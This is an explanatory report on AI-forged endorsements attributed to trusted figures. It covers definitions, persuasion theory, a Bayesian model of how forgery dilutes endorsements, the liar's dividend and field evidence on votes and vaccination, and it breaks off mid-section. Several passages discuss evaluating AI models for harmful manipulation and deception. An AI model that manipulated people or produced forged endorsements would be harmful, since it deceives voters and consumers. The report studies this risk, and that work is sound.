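# Synthetic endorsements from trusted figures: their effect on beliefs and how to measure the risk in AI models

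## What a synthetic endorsement is and how its effect is measured

An endorsement is a public statement in which an identifiable person or group backs a candidate, a product or a claim. The endorser is the person or group who appears to give that backing, whether or not they did. A synthetic endorsement, or forged endorsement, is made with AI and attributed to a real person who never gave it. One such video, with the face and voice of Argentina's former president Mauricio Macri, spread on X hours before a Buenos Aires city election in May 2025. The city's Tribunal Electoral held it to be false in *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025).

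Campaigns and advertisers have long sought endorsements from trusted people, and researchers have long tried to measure their effect. Cloned voices and faces raise the narrower questions of whether a fabricated endorsement persuades people as a real one does, and how much AI models add to the risk.

### What counts as an endorsement

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement as any promotional message for a product that consumers are likely to take as the opinion, finding or experience of someone other than the advertiser. A commercial that shows a famous golfer practising drives is therefore an endorsement of the ball, even though the golfer never speaks. An actor who reads praise of an exercise machine from a script also endorses the machine. An unfamiliar announcer who speaks on behalf of a drug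 company is not making an endorsement, because viewers have no reason to take the praise as the announcer's own opinion.

Under the same definition, the endorser need only "appear to be" a person, group or institution. The Federal Trade Commission explained that it chose this wording to cover writers of fake reviews, non-existent organisations and computer-generated influencers. That is too broad for this report, because a synthetic endorsement always involves a real person. The forger wants to exploit the trust that person already has, and an invented reviewer has no reputation to exploit. The definition is also too narrow, because the Guides cover only commercial promotion, while much of the worry about forgery concerns candidates and public health.

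The evidence covers four kinds of trusted figure. Celebrities are famous and often liked, but they do not usually have special knowledge of what they endorse. Party leaders supply a party cue, which is information about where a party or its leader stands on an issue. Experts know more about a subject than most people do. In-group members belong to a party, faith, ethnic group or other group that the audience counts as its own. One person can be several of these at once. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions deepfake videos in which a union leader seemed to urge members to vote down a contract he had negotiated. He was both the members' leader and a fellow member, and the forged appeal was an unexpected endorsement, meaning one that goes against what the audience believes the endorser usually favours.

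A synthetic endorsement can take the form of text, an image, audio or video. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A fabricated text quotation is therefore not a deepfake, but it can still be a synthetic endorsement, and making one doesn't require imitating a face or voice. The European Union's AI Act also limits its definition of a deepfake to images, audio and video, and has a separate rule for text (European Commission, 2026). The Act's definition is broader in one respect, because the Commission's guidelines count a realistic person who could plausibly exist as an "existing" person.

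### Attacks, avatars and licensed twins

The maker of a forged endorsement needs the audience to keep thinking well of the speaker, so that some of the goodwill passes to the candidate or product. Many political deepfakes instead attack the person they depict. The Copyright Office cites a cloned voice of a Chicago mayoral candidate who seemed to condone police brutality. A study of an attack therefore measures what the audience thinks of the person in the clip, while a study of an endorsement measures what it thinks of the thing that person seems to back. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) reports that deepfakes can lower attitudes towards a politician whom they show in a bad light, but that result doesn't establish whether a forged endorsement would raise support for someone else.

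Some forgeries could both promote the person endorsed and discredit the supposed endorser. During the 2019 British election campaign, a deepfake made to warn people about deepfakes showed Boris Johnson endorsing his opponent, Jeremy Corbyn. A Conservative who believed it might have thought better of Corbyn, or just worse of Johnson.

An openly artificial influencer is a computer-generated character that isn't based on a real person. Protzmann (2026), in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, distinguishes the "synthetic performer", whom nobody could recognise as a real person, from the "digital replica", which depicts an actual one. Since 9 June 2026, a New York law has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers conspicuously. People may like such a character and buy what it recommends, but it doesn't use a real person's name. *Artificial influencers, artificial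 designs* (2025) reviewed 157 experiments on these characters and found that most test the effects of disclosure. That limits their use here, because a forged endorsement depends on the audience not knowing that it is fake.

A licensed digital likeness may look exactly like a forgery, but the person it depicts has consented to it. According to Digiday's *The Rundown*, the TikTok star Khaby Lame signed a $975 million deal with a company that licensed the rights to his AI twin, which would reportedly sell products in his place. *Protect yourself at all times*, a note on digital twins from the law firm Macfarlanes, describes unauthorized deepfake advertisements in which Oprah Winfrey seems to promote fraudulent wellness products.

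Protzmann warns that some uses of a person's replica break advertising law even when the person has agreed, because the Federal Trade Commission expects an endorsement to reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. A licensed replica could, for example, praise a face cream that the person has never used. Such an advertisement misleads, but it falls outside the definition of a synthetic endorsement because the person did lend their name to it.

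A public figure who regrets a genuine endorsement can also claim the recording is fake, and this excuse becomes more plausible as fakes become more common. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend.

### Exposure and acceptance

Persuasion takes two steps: exposure, in which a message reaches a person, and acceptance, in which the person changes their view because of it. The distinction goes back to the political scientist John Zaller, who described receiving and accepting a message in 1992. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) object that nearly all research on political persuasion by AI skips exposure by studying people who have no choice but to see the message. The effect on a whole population is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on those people. For example, a forgery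 that shifts its viewers by 10 percentage points but reaches only 1% of voters shifts the electorate by 0.1 percentage points.

Many forgeries fail because few people see them. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most deepfakes in that election reached only small audiences and came from accounts with little visibility. This is only partly reassuring. Highly realistic fabricated images were rare but drew more engagement than most other political categories, so an average over all the deepfakes hides the few that drew high engagement. The detector used for the count also missed some synthetic images because it was set to avoid false alarms.

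Acceptance is easier to measure but also easier to overstate. Chen and colleagues had some participants watch a three-minute video of a teacher and others chat with an AI model, both making the case that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Support rose immediately by about 13 percentage points, and roughly 5 of those points remained about a month later. But viewers had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention, so the team asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of such an effect would survive in a real YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14 percent, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. The median would reduce the lasting 5 points to 0.7, and the lowest answer, which the team chose out of caution, would reduce them to 0.05. Because the experts' answers differed by a factor of sixty, the conversion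 rate is still unknown, and any forecast for forged endorsements that starts from survey data is uncertain for the same reason.

### Attitude, intention and behaviour

An endorsement may change an attitude (what a person thinks of the candidate, product or claim), an intention (what the person plans to do) or behaviour (what the person does). One often changes without the others. A voter can warm to a candidate and still vote for the other party, and someone may intend to get vaccinated but never book the appointment. A shopper may also pick a brand because the face on the packet is familiar, without rating the product any higher. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), therefore recorded beliefs, commitments in principle and commitments of money separately.

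Studies sometimes use people's ratings of how persuasive a message is as a stand-in for these outcomes. Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings rarely correlate with the change a message actually produces.

### Reading an effect size

Many of the studies report a percentage-point effect, which is the share of people holding a view in the treated group minus the share in the control group. Suppose a town is about to vote on a new tram line, and researchers randomly divide 1,000 residents into two groups of 500. The treated group hears a forged recording of a much-loved local football coach backing the tram, and the control group hears a recording about gardening. Afterwards, 45 percent of the treated group (225 people) support the tram, compared with 40 percent of the control group (200 people), so the effect is 5 percentage points.

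This five-point rise is a 12.5 percent increase in support, not a 5 percent one. It is also a net change, so the coach may have won over five people in every hundred and left the others as they were, or he may have won over eight and put off three.

Two random groups would differ a little even if the recording had no effect. A confidence interval accounts for this chance variation. Researchers first compute the standard error, which here is √(0.45 × 0.55/500 + 0.40 × 0.60/500), or about 3.1 percentage points, and then go 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. This is called a 95 percent interval because intervals built this way contain the true effect in about 95 of every 100 studies. For the tram, it runs from about −1 to +11 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a very large one. With 5,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval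 would narrow to about 3 to 7 points, and it would no longer be plausible that the recording had no effect.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If people listen more carefully in a study than they would on a bus, a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting the resulting bias.

Some studies instead report how far answers move along a scale. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot moved an index of three immigration questions by 0.363 points on a five-point scale (standard error 0.027, an interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.42). Scale points have no fixed conversion to percentage points, so comparing results in the two units requires the original data.

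A good deal also depends on how people came to see the message:

- A survey experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to messages and then asks for their views, can establish that a message changes what people say they think once they have attended to it.
- A field experiment, which randomly assigns real-world exposure and measures behaviour, can establish that a message changes what people do in their ordinary surroundings.
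- A natural experiment, which uses differences in exposure that the researchers did not create, can establish the effect of a real event that nobody could have staged, provided that the more and the less exposed people would otherwise have behaved alike.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is a form of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. On this view, the process of manipulation is harmful even when it fails, because it does not respect the person's judgement. Harm as an outcome occurs only if the person changes their beliefs or behaviour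 to their detriment. Tests of AI models similarly distinguish propensity, which is how often a model attempts a kind of influence, from efficacy, which is how much those attempts change people's beliefs or behaviour.

A genuine endorsement can be good evidence. A patient who knows little about heart drugs is right to give weight to a cardiologist's recommendation, partly because the cardiologist could have declined to make it. A forged clip of the same recommendation is not evidence of the cardiologist's view, because the forger would have made it whatever the cardiologist thought.

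A forged endorsement is deceptive even when the claim it supports is true. If the drug in the forged clip really works, the patient's belief about the drug is true, but it is based on a false belief about the cardiologist. The European Commission's guidelines allow for such a case because they separate authenticity (whether the content's source and the way it was made are what they purport to be) from truthfulness (whether what it represents is correct). Content that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful can count as a deep fake.

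The forged clip misleads the patient even if the cardiologist would have agreed with it, because the patient took it as a report of a judgement already made, not as someone's guess about one. Protzmann argues that in advertising, an "AI-generated" label is not enough when the core deception is a human endorsement that does not exist.

The definitions differ on intent. Under the Commission's definition, content can be a deep fake even if its maker never meant to mislead anyone, whereas Akbulut and colleagues define deception as deliberate. A supporter who forwards a forged clip in good faith therefore deceives nobody under their definition. The false belief still spreads, and an experiment can measure its effects.

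### The missing evidence

The ideal evidence would come from studies that show people a forged endorsement by someone they trust and then record what they think and do. There is still little direct evidence of this kind, and most of what exists is indirect. Evidence on genuine endorsements is plentiful, but applying it to forgeries requires assuming that the audience believes the forgery is real. There is also a fair amount of evidence on forged attacks, but those clips are meant to damage the person they show, while an endorsement works only if that person's standing survives. Even a sound estimate of a forged endorsement's effect would not measure the uplift from AI, which is the extra effect or saving that a model gives over the tools people already had, such as a photo editor or a good impressionist.

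## Theory: why an endorsement changes a belief and what forgery does to it

How far the evidence on genuine endorsements applies to forgeries depends on why endorsements work. One of the founding experiments on this question used false attributions. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students a booklet of four short articles, on antihistamine drugs, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. The experimenters had prepared the articles themselves and varied only the source named at the end of each. Some students read that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer thought an atomic submarine feasible, and others read the same text attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In an earlier survey, about 94 percent of the class had called Oppenheimer trustworthy and about 1 percent had said so of *Pravda*, so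 the Oppenheimer version was in effect a forged statement by a trusted figure, made without AI.

The main analysis covers 61 students and 244 readings. Under a trusted name, a net 23.0 percent of readings moved the student's opinion towards the article, compared with 6.6 percent under a distrusted name. Students learned the facts about equally well under both (84 and 82 percent of quiz answers were right), so the name affected whether they accepted the article's view but not how much they learned. The effect varied widely by topic. On submarines the figures were 36 percent and zero, while on cinemas a gossip columnist whom few students trusted was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

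Hovland and Weiss had no group that read the articles without a name, so they couldn't tell whether Oppenheimer's name made an article more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made it less so. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled later experiments and found that messages from credible sources persuaded no better than the same messages with no source given. They guess that readers assume an unattributed message comes from a credible source. If so, a forger gains little by adding a trusted name to a text that already argues well. The name should matter more when the message contains little else, as in many endorsements.

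### Four explanations

Economists and political scientists mostly treat an endorsement as information. The voter learns the judgement of someone who knows more, but not the reasons for it. Grossman and Helpman (1999), in *Competing for Endorsements*, describe endorsements as a simple language between the leaders of an interest group and its members. For example, farmers may not know which party's trade policy would help them. Their leaders know but can't explain it to everyone, so they endorse a party, and the farmers weigh that endorsement against their views of the parties on other issues. Candidates then compete for the leaders' support, which sometimes harms the public.

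A group's endorsement can also inform voters who don't belong to the group. McDermott (2006), in *Not for Members Only*, argues that when a group with clear policy preferences backs a candidate, every voter learns something about that candidate's ideology. Celebrities rarely have a known policy programme, but Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, suggest that their endorsements may still signal a candidate's personal quality with little or no effort from the voter.

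On this view, a biased endorser can be more useful than a neutral one. Randall Calvert showed in 1985 how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice, and *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied his model to foreign policy. If a general who has favoured every other intervention advises against this one, the president learns something a neutral adviser could not have told him. Unexpected endorsements should therefore move people most, as Chiang and Knight found for newspapers. Advertisers who used Donald Trump's praise of vaccines relied on the same reasoning. But in the model in *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007), an adviser who disagrees with the decision maker reveals less of the evidence she finds, though she works harder to find it.

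The shortcut explanation depends on how much effort people put into judging a message. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model (1986), people who are able and willing to think about a message judge its arguments, while people who are distracted or uninterested rely on an easy cue such as the speaker's credibility. Chaiken (1980) likewise emphasized the simple rules people use to judge a message without studying it. Unlike the information account, the shortcut explanation implies that an endorsement should matter most to people who are paying the least attention, and that its effect should fade sooner than one that rests on arguments.

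Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed Californians who faced five complicated ballot measures on insurance reform, and found that poorly informed voters who knew where the insurance industry stood voted much as well-informed voters did. But such voters depend heavily on knowing the industry's position. Lupia's earlier thesis, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), showed that rational voters who lack certain kinds of information can vote for the outcome they like least. A forged endorsement can mislead voters about the position they rely on.

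It is less clear which features of a source people rely on. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) showed 199 British participants arguments written by GPT-4 under different source labels. Participants rated how likely a character in a dialogue was to take a fictional stomach drug. The rating was 77 out of 100 when the argument was attributed to a medical doctor, 71 for an average citizen and 57 for a medically trained AI. The difference between doctor and citizen was not statistically significant, so being human seems to have mattered more than being an expert. However, these ratings don't directly measure whether participants changed their own minds.

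A party member may also follow the leader out of group loyalty, because following is part of belonging, whatever the leader knows. The same endorsement should then attract the group's members and repel its opponents. Garthwaite and Moore cite a field experiment in Pennsylvania in which Republicans became less likely to vote for two Democrats after hearing that a liberal group had endorsed them. Loyalty and information explain this result equally well, since the Republicans may have concluded from the endorsement that the candidates were liberal. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to describe the candidates' positions before revealing the endorsement. The endorsement should then have little effect if people use it to infer those positions, and about the same effect as before if they are following their side.

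Finally, liking may transfer from the endorser to the thing endorsed. An early version of this idea is Charles Osgood and Percy Tannenbaum's principle of congruity, which Schramm reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). Someone who admires a singer and dislikes a brand of beer will think somewhat better of the beer and somewhat worse of the singer after hearing the singer praise it. This is the only account whose mechanism includes a loss of liking for the endorser. It also allows an endorsement to work when the endorser plainly knows nothing about the product.

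### A model of forged endorsements

The information account is the easiest to express mathematically. Suppose a candidate is either good or bad, and a voter thinks the two equally likely. A trusted figure endorses good candidates with probability *a* and bad ones with probability *b*. When there is no genuine endorsement, a forger supplies a fake with probability *f*, whether the candidate is good or bad. The voter can't tell fake endorsements from real ones, and so sees an apparent endorsement with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*f* if the candidate is good and *b* + (1 − *b*)*f* if the candidate is bad.

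Bayes' rule says that the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the candidate is good:

LR = (a + (1 − a)f) / (b + (1 − b)f)

Because the voter starts at even odds, her new belief that the candidate is good is simply LR / (1 + LR).

Suppose there are 100 good candidates and 100 bad ones, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. Without forgery, 60 good and 20 bad candidates have an endorsement, so an endorsed candidate is good with probability 60/80, or 0.75. If f = 0.1, the forger adds fakes for 4 of the 40 good candidates who lack an endorsement and for 8 of the 80 bad ones. Of the 92 candidates who then appear to have an endorsement, 64 are good, so seeing an endorsement raises belief to only 0.70.

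An unexpected endorser backs few good candidates of this kind (a = 0.3) and almost no bad ones (b = 0.03). Genuine endorsements then go to 30 good candidates and 3 bad ones, and belief reaches 0.91. When f = 0.1, the forger adds fake endorsements for 7 good candidates and 9.7 bad ones, and belief drops to 0.74.

| Forgery rate *f* | Belief after an ordinary endorsement | Share forged | Belief after an unexpected endorsement | Share forged |
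|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0% | 0.91 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 13% | 0.74 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 43% | 0.56 | 72% |

At f = 0.1, the unexpected endorsement raises belief above the starting point of 0.5 by about 40 percent less than it would without forgery, and the ordinary one by about 22 percent less. The unexpected endorsement loses more because someone who rarely endorses gives a forger more chances to fake an endorsement, so a larger share of what appears under that name is fake. Once f passes about 0.24, the unexpected endorsement is the weaker of the two. For any endorser, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/f, because its numerator can't exceed 1 and its denominator can't fall below f. With f = 0.1, even an endorser who never errs can multiply the odds by no more than ten.

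The table applies the same forgery rate to both endorsers, which probably makes the unexpected one look more reliable than it is, because a forger facing trusting viewers would rather fake the endorsement that raises their belief to 0.91. Such a forgery may also reach people who avoid sources they disagree with. Calvert showed that a rational person may prefer sources that share her leanings, and in an experiment that Montanari and Nunnari (2024) report in *Audi Alteram Partem*, subjects tended to choose such sources when both sides were equally reliable. A fake endorsement of an opponent by a voter's own party leader would appear to come from someone she already listens to.

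### Viewers who allow for forgery and viewers who don't

A viewer who ignores forgery raises her belief that a candidate is good to 0.75 after every apparent endorsement by the ordinary endorser, real or fake. When she sees no endorsement, she lowers it to 0.33, because good candidates are more likely to be endorsed. Her average belief across all candidates is 0.525 when f = 0.1 and 0.625 when f = 0.5. Only half of the candidates are good, so forgery makes her overestimate them on average. If two accounts post the same fake and she counts the posts as separate endorsements, her belief rises to 0.9.

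A viewer who knows f forms beliefs that are right on average, but an individual fake still raises her belief to 0.70, from the 0.33 she would have held without it. She also has to apply the same discount to genuine endorsements, so an unexpected one raises her belief only to 0.74. In this model, forgery gives trusting viewers false beliefs and reduces what wary viewers learn from genuine endorsements. To avoid both problems, a viewer would need some way to tell fakes from genuine recordings.

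The model also implies that a complete correction would leave the candidate worse off than if the viewer had heard nothing about the endorser. Forgers act only where no genuine endorsement exists, so a viewer who learns that a clip is fake also learns that the endorser stayed silent. Her belief should then fall to 0.33, below the 0.5 at which she began.

If forgers work only for bad candidates, perhaps because good ones refuse their help, the top of the fraction becomes just *a*. An apparent endorsement then counts against the candidate once f exceeds 0.5 for the ordinary endorser or 0.28 for the unexpected one. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) explores a related reversal, in which negative information strengthens a voter's good opinion of a candidate. It shows that this reversal, which psychologists often take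 as a sign of motivated reasoning, can also arise among rational voters.

### The liar's dividend

Viewers have to guess f, and other people can try to influence the guess. If the true rate is 0.1 but a viewer believes it is 0.5, a genuine unexpected endorsement will raise her belief only to 0.56. The same arithmetic applies to a genuine recording that embarrasses a politician, so he can protect himself by persuading people that anyone could have faked it.

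Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this excuse in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party and none still active, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In three of the studies everyone read about the scandal, and in the other two the researchers randomly assigned people to text or video. In four of the studies, some participants then saw a reply written by the researchers, which either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed the politician's opponents, while a control group saw no reply. Participants rated on five-point scales whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

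When the report was text, the false claims raised support for the politician. Pooled across studies, support rose by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) after the appeal to uncertainty and by 0.21 after the attack on opponents. In the first study, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. When the report was a video, three of four comparisons showed no clear gain. The fourth, from November 2022, showed a rise of 0.14 standard deviations after the attack on opponents.

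The Bayesian model predicts this gap if people think video is harder to fake than text. It also predicts that the gap will shrink as people learn that it isn't. These experiments took place before convincing video generators were widely available, so they don't show how well the excuse works against video now.

Other results fit the model less well. Only participants in the fifth study were asked plainly whether the politician had "really said" the words, and there belief fell from 44 percent to about 35 percent. In the earlier studies, which used a vaguer question, support rose but belief didn't change consistently. A simple denial that didn't mention misinformation worked almost as well as the claim of fakery, and the difference of 0.06 standard deviations could easily be chance, so politicians may be getting much the same benefit from lying as they always did. Loyalty doesn't fully explain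 the results either, since the attack on opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the other.

None of these politicians was disowning an endorsement. The excuse should be harder to sustain for an endorsement, at least when a rival campaign makes it, because an endorser who meant what they said can repeat it in public.

### The sleeper effect

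A Bayesian viewer never forgets why she discounted a message, but real people do. When Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again after four weeks, the net share of readings that had moved opinion towards a trusted source had fallen from 23.0 to 12.3 percent. For distrusted sources it had risen from 6.6 to 14.0 percent, so trusted sources no longer had an advantage. Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive as people stop thinking about its discredited source. Many students could still name the source when asked, and Hovland and Weiss concluded that the effect can occur without forgetting, as long as people stop connecting the source with the content.

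Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis covers 72 data sets from 24 reports. Messages from credible sources lost 0.21 standard deviations of persuasion between the first test and the later one. Messages that came with a reason for doubt, such as a distrusted source or a note saying that the message was false, gained 0.08. But people who had seen no message also moved by 0.08, so on average the persuasion held steady rather than rising. A real rise, known as a sleeper effect, averaged 0.25 and appeared when the reason for doubt came after the message and the audience had been able and motivated to think about the message. The rise was also larger when the reason for doubt had at first cancelled most of the message's effect. Most of the participants were students, and the typical group had only 27 people.

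A debunked forgery meets the condition on timing, because people usually see the clip before the correction. The resemblance is otherwise imperfect. Messages in these experiments averaged about 500 words and made around five arguments, which people could remember after forgetting the source. A forged endorsement may contain little besides its source, so a viewer who forgets who spoke has little left to persuade her. The danger is that she remembers the archbishop endorsing the candidate but forgets that the clip was fake. Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017) studied a closer case in *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators* and found that weak messages from credible sources can also become more persuasive over time. Such slow changes hardly matter for a forgery released hours before a vote, like the Macri video in Buenos Aires.

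### When loyalty or liking does the work

In the model, people want to know whether the candidate is good. A committed partisan may instead want a reason to stay with her side, and a clip of her leader can supply one however likely it is to be fake. Her response then depends on whose side the speaker is on, and very little on the values of *a*, *b* and *f*. The model also predicts that a leader who unexpectedly praises the other party will be very persuasive, but loyal followers may just think worse of him, as Conservatives might have after the Johnson deepfake.

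An endorsement may also work through liking, if a familiar face makes a product or candidate more attractive by mere association. Learning that the clip is fake may not undo this effect, so a candidate should keep some of the support gained from it. If the endorsement instead worked as information, support should fall below its level before the clip once viewers learn of the forgery.

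## Field evidence on votes and vaccination

Endorsers tend to back candidates whom their followers already like. If union members vote for the candidate their union endorsed, they may have followed the endorsement, or they may have preferred that candidate anyway. To tell the difference, researchers need to compare people whose exposure to an endorsement differed for reasons unrelated to their views. A few studies have come close to this with genuine endorsements, and their results suggest how much a forged one might influence people who believed it.

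### An endorsement between similar candidates

The talk-show host Oprah Winfrey endorsed Barack Obama on 1 May 2007, eight months before the first votes of the Democratic presidential primary. She had never endorsed a candidate before, so her local popularity until then should have had little to do with politics. Garthwaite and Moore measured that popularity by the 2005 circulation per adult of *O, The Oprah Magazine* in 2,610 counties. They tested whether Obama did better where more people bought the magazine, comparing counties within the same state and adjusting for race, sex, age, education, income and many other factors.

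In states that held ordinary primaries, Obama's share of the vote was about 0.34 percentage points higher where the circulation of Winfrey's magazine was 10 percent higher. In caucus states, where far fewer people take part, the difference was 0.63 points. Garthwaite and Moore also measured her influence by the jump in local sales of seven books after she chose them for her book club, and again found that Obama did better where she had more influence.

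They predicted the vote with and without the endorsement and estimated that it gained Obama 1,015,559 votes in total, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 423,123 to 1,596,995. The estimate is about 3 percent of the 33.4 million votes cast in the 45 states and the District of Columbia that they studied. Obama led Hillary Clinton there by 278,966 votes, which is less than even the bottom of the interval.

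The estimate assumes that, among otherwise similar counties, those with more of Winfrey's readers didn't already lean towards Obama. Garthwaite and Moore looked for such a leaning in four places:

- In the 2004 Illinois primary for the US Senate, which Obama won, he did no better in counties where the magazine sold well.
- Members of the House of Representatives from districts with high circulation did not have more liberal voting records.
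- Democrats did no better in high-circulation counties in the Senate elections of 2002, 2004 and 2006.
- Adjusting for the circulation of *Self* and *People*, two magazines with similar readers, made the estimate larger, and adjusting for *Ebony*, a magazine with mostly Black readers, hardly changed it.

These checks are less reassuring than they look. The House and Senate results concern a preference for liberals or Democrats, but Obama and Clinton were both Democrats with similar policies, so a county could have preferred Obama without particularly favouring liberals. The Illinois primary is the only check that involves Obama. It covers 102 counties, and its standard error is nearly five times as large as the effect Garthwaite and Moore found in 2008, so it could easily have missed an existing preference. The magazine comparison is more convincing, because places where *Self* sold well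 seem to have favoured Clinton.

Among the 300 largest counties, the quarter with the highest circulation gained Obama donors relative to the rest in the three months after the endorsement. Donations to the Republicans John McCain and Mitt Romney showed no such pattern. Comparing donations over time removes any lasting differences between the counties, so this is the best evidence that the endorsement itself mattered. But the result depends on the cutoff, since splitting the counties at the median showed no effect.

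The turnout estimate is harder to believe. The same method yields an estimate that Winfrey brought out 2.2 million additional voters (interval 1.7 to 2.7 million), more than twice the number of votes Obama is estimated to have gained. Garthwaite and Moore suggest that her fans may have brought their partners along, or that people may have taken her endorsement as a sign that the election was important. Another possibility is that people in places with many magazine readers were unusually interested in the 2008 race for reasons the adjustments missed. If so, the estimate of Obama's votes could be wrong for the same reason.

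A primary like this one is close to the best case for an endorser. The candidates share a party label and agree on most things, so a hint about a candidate's personal qualities can matter more than in a general election, where most voters can rely on the party label and known policy differences. Winfrey was also among the most influential celebrities in the world, and Garthwaite and Moore regard their estimate as a likely upper bound for celebrity endorsements.

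### Surprise and backlash

Newspapers endorse candidates in general elections too, where party matters more. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004 using daily surveys of which newspaper people read and whom they planned to vote for. Because they knew the date of each endorsement, they could compare a newspaper's readers interviewed after it with similar readers interviewed before. This removes much of the bias from people choosing newspapers they already agree with.

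Their explanation is a version of the Bayesian argument that advice against an adviser's known bias is more informative. In the model set out in Chiang and Knight's 2009 draft of *Media Bias and Influence*, editors receive some information about which candidate is better. They endorse the Democrat if this information favours him by more than a threshold *p*, which is higher for a more right-leaning newspaper. A reader who knows *p* then raises her opinion of the Democrat in proportion to

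φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at *p* and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of *p*. For a neutral newspaper (p = 0) the ratio is 0.80. For one that leans a standard deviation to the left it is 0.29, and for one that leans equally far to the right it is 1.53. The right-leaning newspaper's endorsement of a Democrat should therefore move a reader about five times as much as the left-leaning newspaper's.

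The results are in the direction the model predicts. When the study first circulated, The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008) reported that an unsurprising endorsement changed less than 1 percent of voters' preferences and a surprising one up to 3 percent. Endorsements from the most biased newspapers had little or no influence. Moderate voters and people who relied less on television for news responded more than others.

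The surveys recorded voting intentions, not votes. The weakest assumption is that nothing else changed for a newspaper's readers around the time of its endorsement. Chiang and Knight adjust for national events, which reach everyone, but not for a newspaper's own reporting. They cite several studies in which newspapers' endorsements were correlated with the slant of their news coverage. If a newspaper's coverage of its candidate also became more favorable around that time, the estimate includes the effect of that coverage.

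This problem is greater in the British case. Several newspapers changed sides between the general elections of 1992 and 1997, including the *Sun*, which moved from the Conservatives to Labour. In 2009, Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz used these changes to study newspapers' influence on readers, and according to Chiang and Knight they found large persuasive effects. Because they compared changes over time, readers' long-standing politics can't explain the result. But a newspaper that changes its party may print months of friendlier stories as well as a leading article on the eve of the vote, and its owners may have switched because they saw their readers drifting that way. The result is better read as the effect of a newspaper's whole change of allegiance than of a single endorsement, which is all a forged clip would imitate.

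An endorsement can also lose votes, as a liberal group's endorsement did among Republicans in a Pennsylvania field experiment that Garthwaite and Moore cite. Kevin Arceneaux and Robin Kolodny, who published the experiment in 2009, studied two Democratic candidates for the state legislature. Because who heard about the endorsement was randomized, this evidence is in one respect stronger than the evidence on Winfrey. But it covers only one group and two candidates, in a kind of race that voters often know little about.

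The Pennsylvania result suggests that the million votes in the Winfrey estimate may be what remained after some voters who disliked her had turned away from Obama, since Garthwaite and Moore can identify only the net effect. It also means that a forged endorsement could be intended to harm the candidate it names. Someone who wanted to hurt a moderate Democrat could fabricate praise from a figure whom moderate voters can't stand. A test that counts only gains in support would record such a forgery as a failure.

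### Trump's advertisement for the vaccine

By late October 2021, about 60 percent of unvaccinated American adults were Republicans. Donald Trump had recommended the COVID-19 vaccines in interviews but had done little to publicize his support since leaving office. In a survey that August and September, 40 percent of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in his advice on the vaccine, compared with 23 percent for their own doctor's advice. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether his endorsement could get people vaccinated.

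The researchers made a 27-second YouTube advertisement, mainly from genuine Fox broadcasts. Viewers couldn't skip the first five seconds, in which a presenter announced that Trump was urging all Americans to get the vaccine. They selected 2,168 counties where at most half of residents were fully vaccinated and randomly assigned about half of the counties to receive the advertisement. Official vaccination counts were available for 1,014 of the treated counties and 1,018 of the others. From 14 to 31 October, YouTube showed the advertisement 11.6 million times to about 6 million people, for just under $100,000.

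First doses rose by about 103 more in the average treated county than in the average control county. Over 1,014 counties, that is 104,036 more vaccinations, or roughly one for each dollar spent. But the standard error is 78.7, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −52 to +257 per county, or from about 52,000 fewer vaccinations to about 260,000 more in total.

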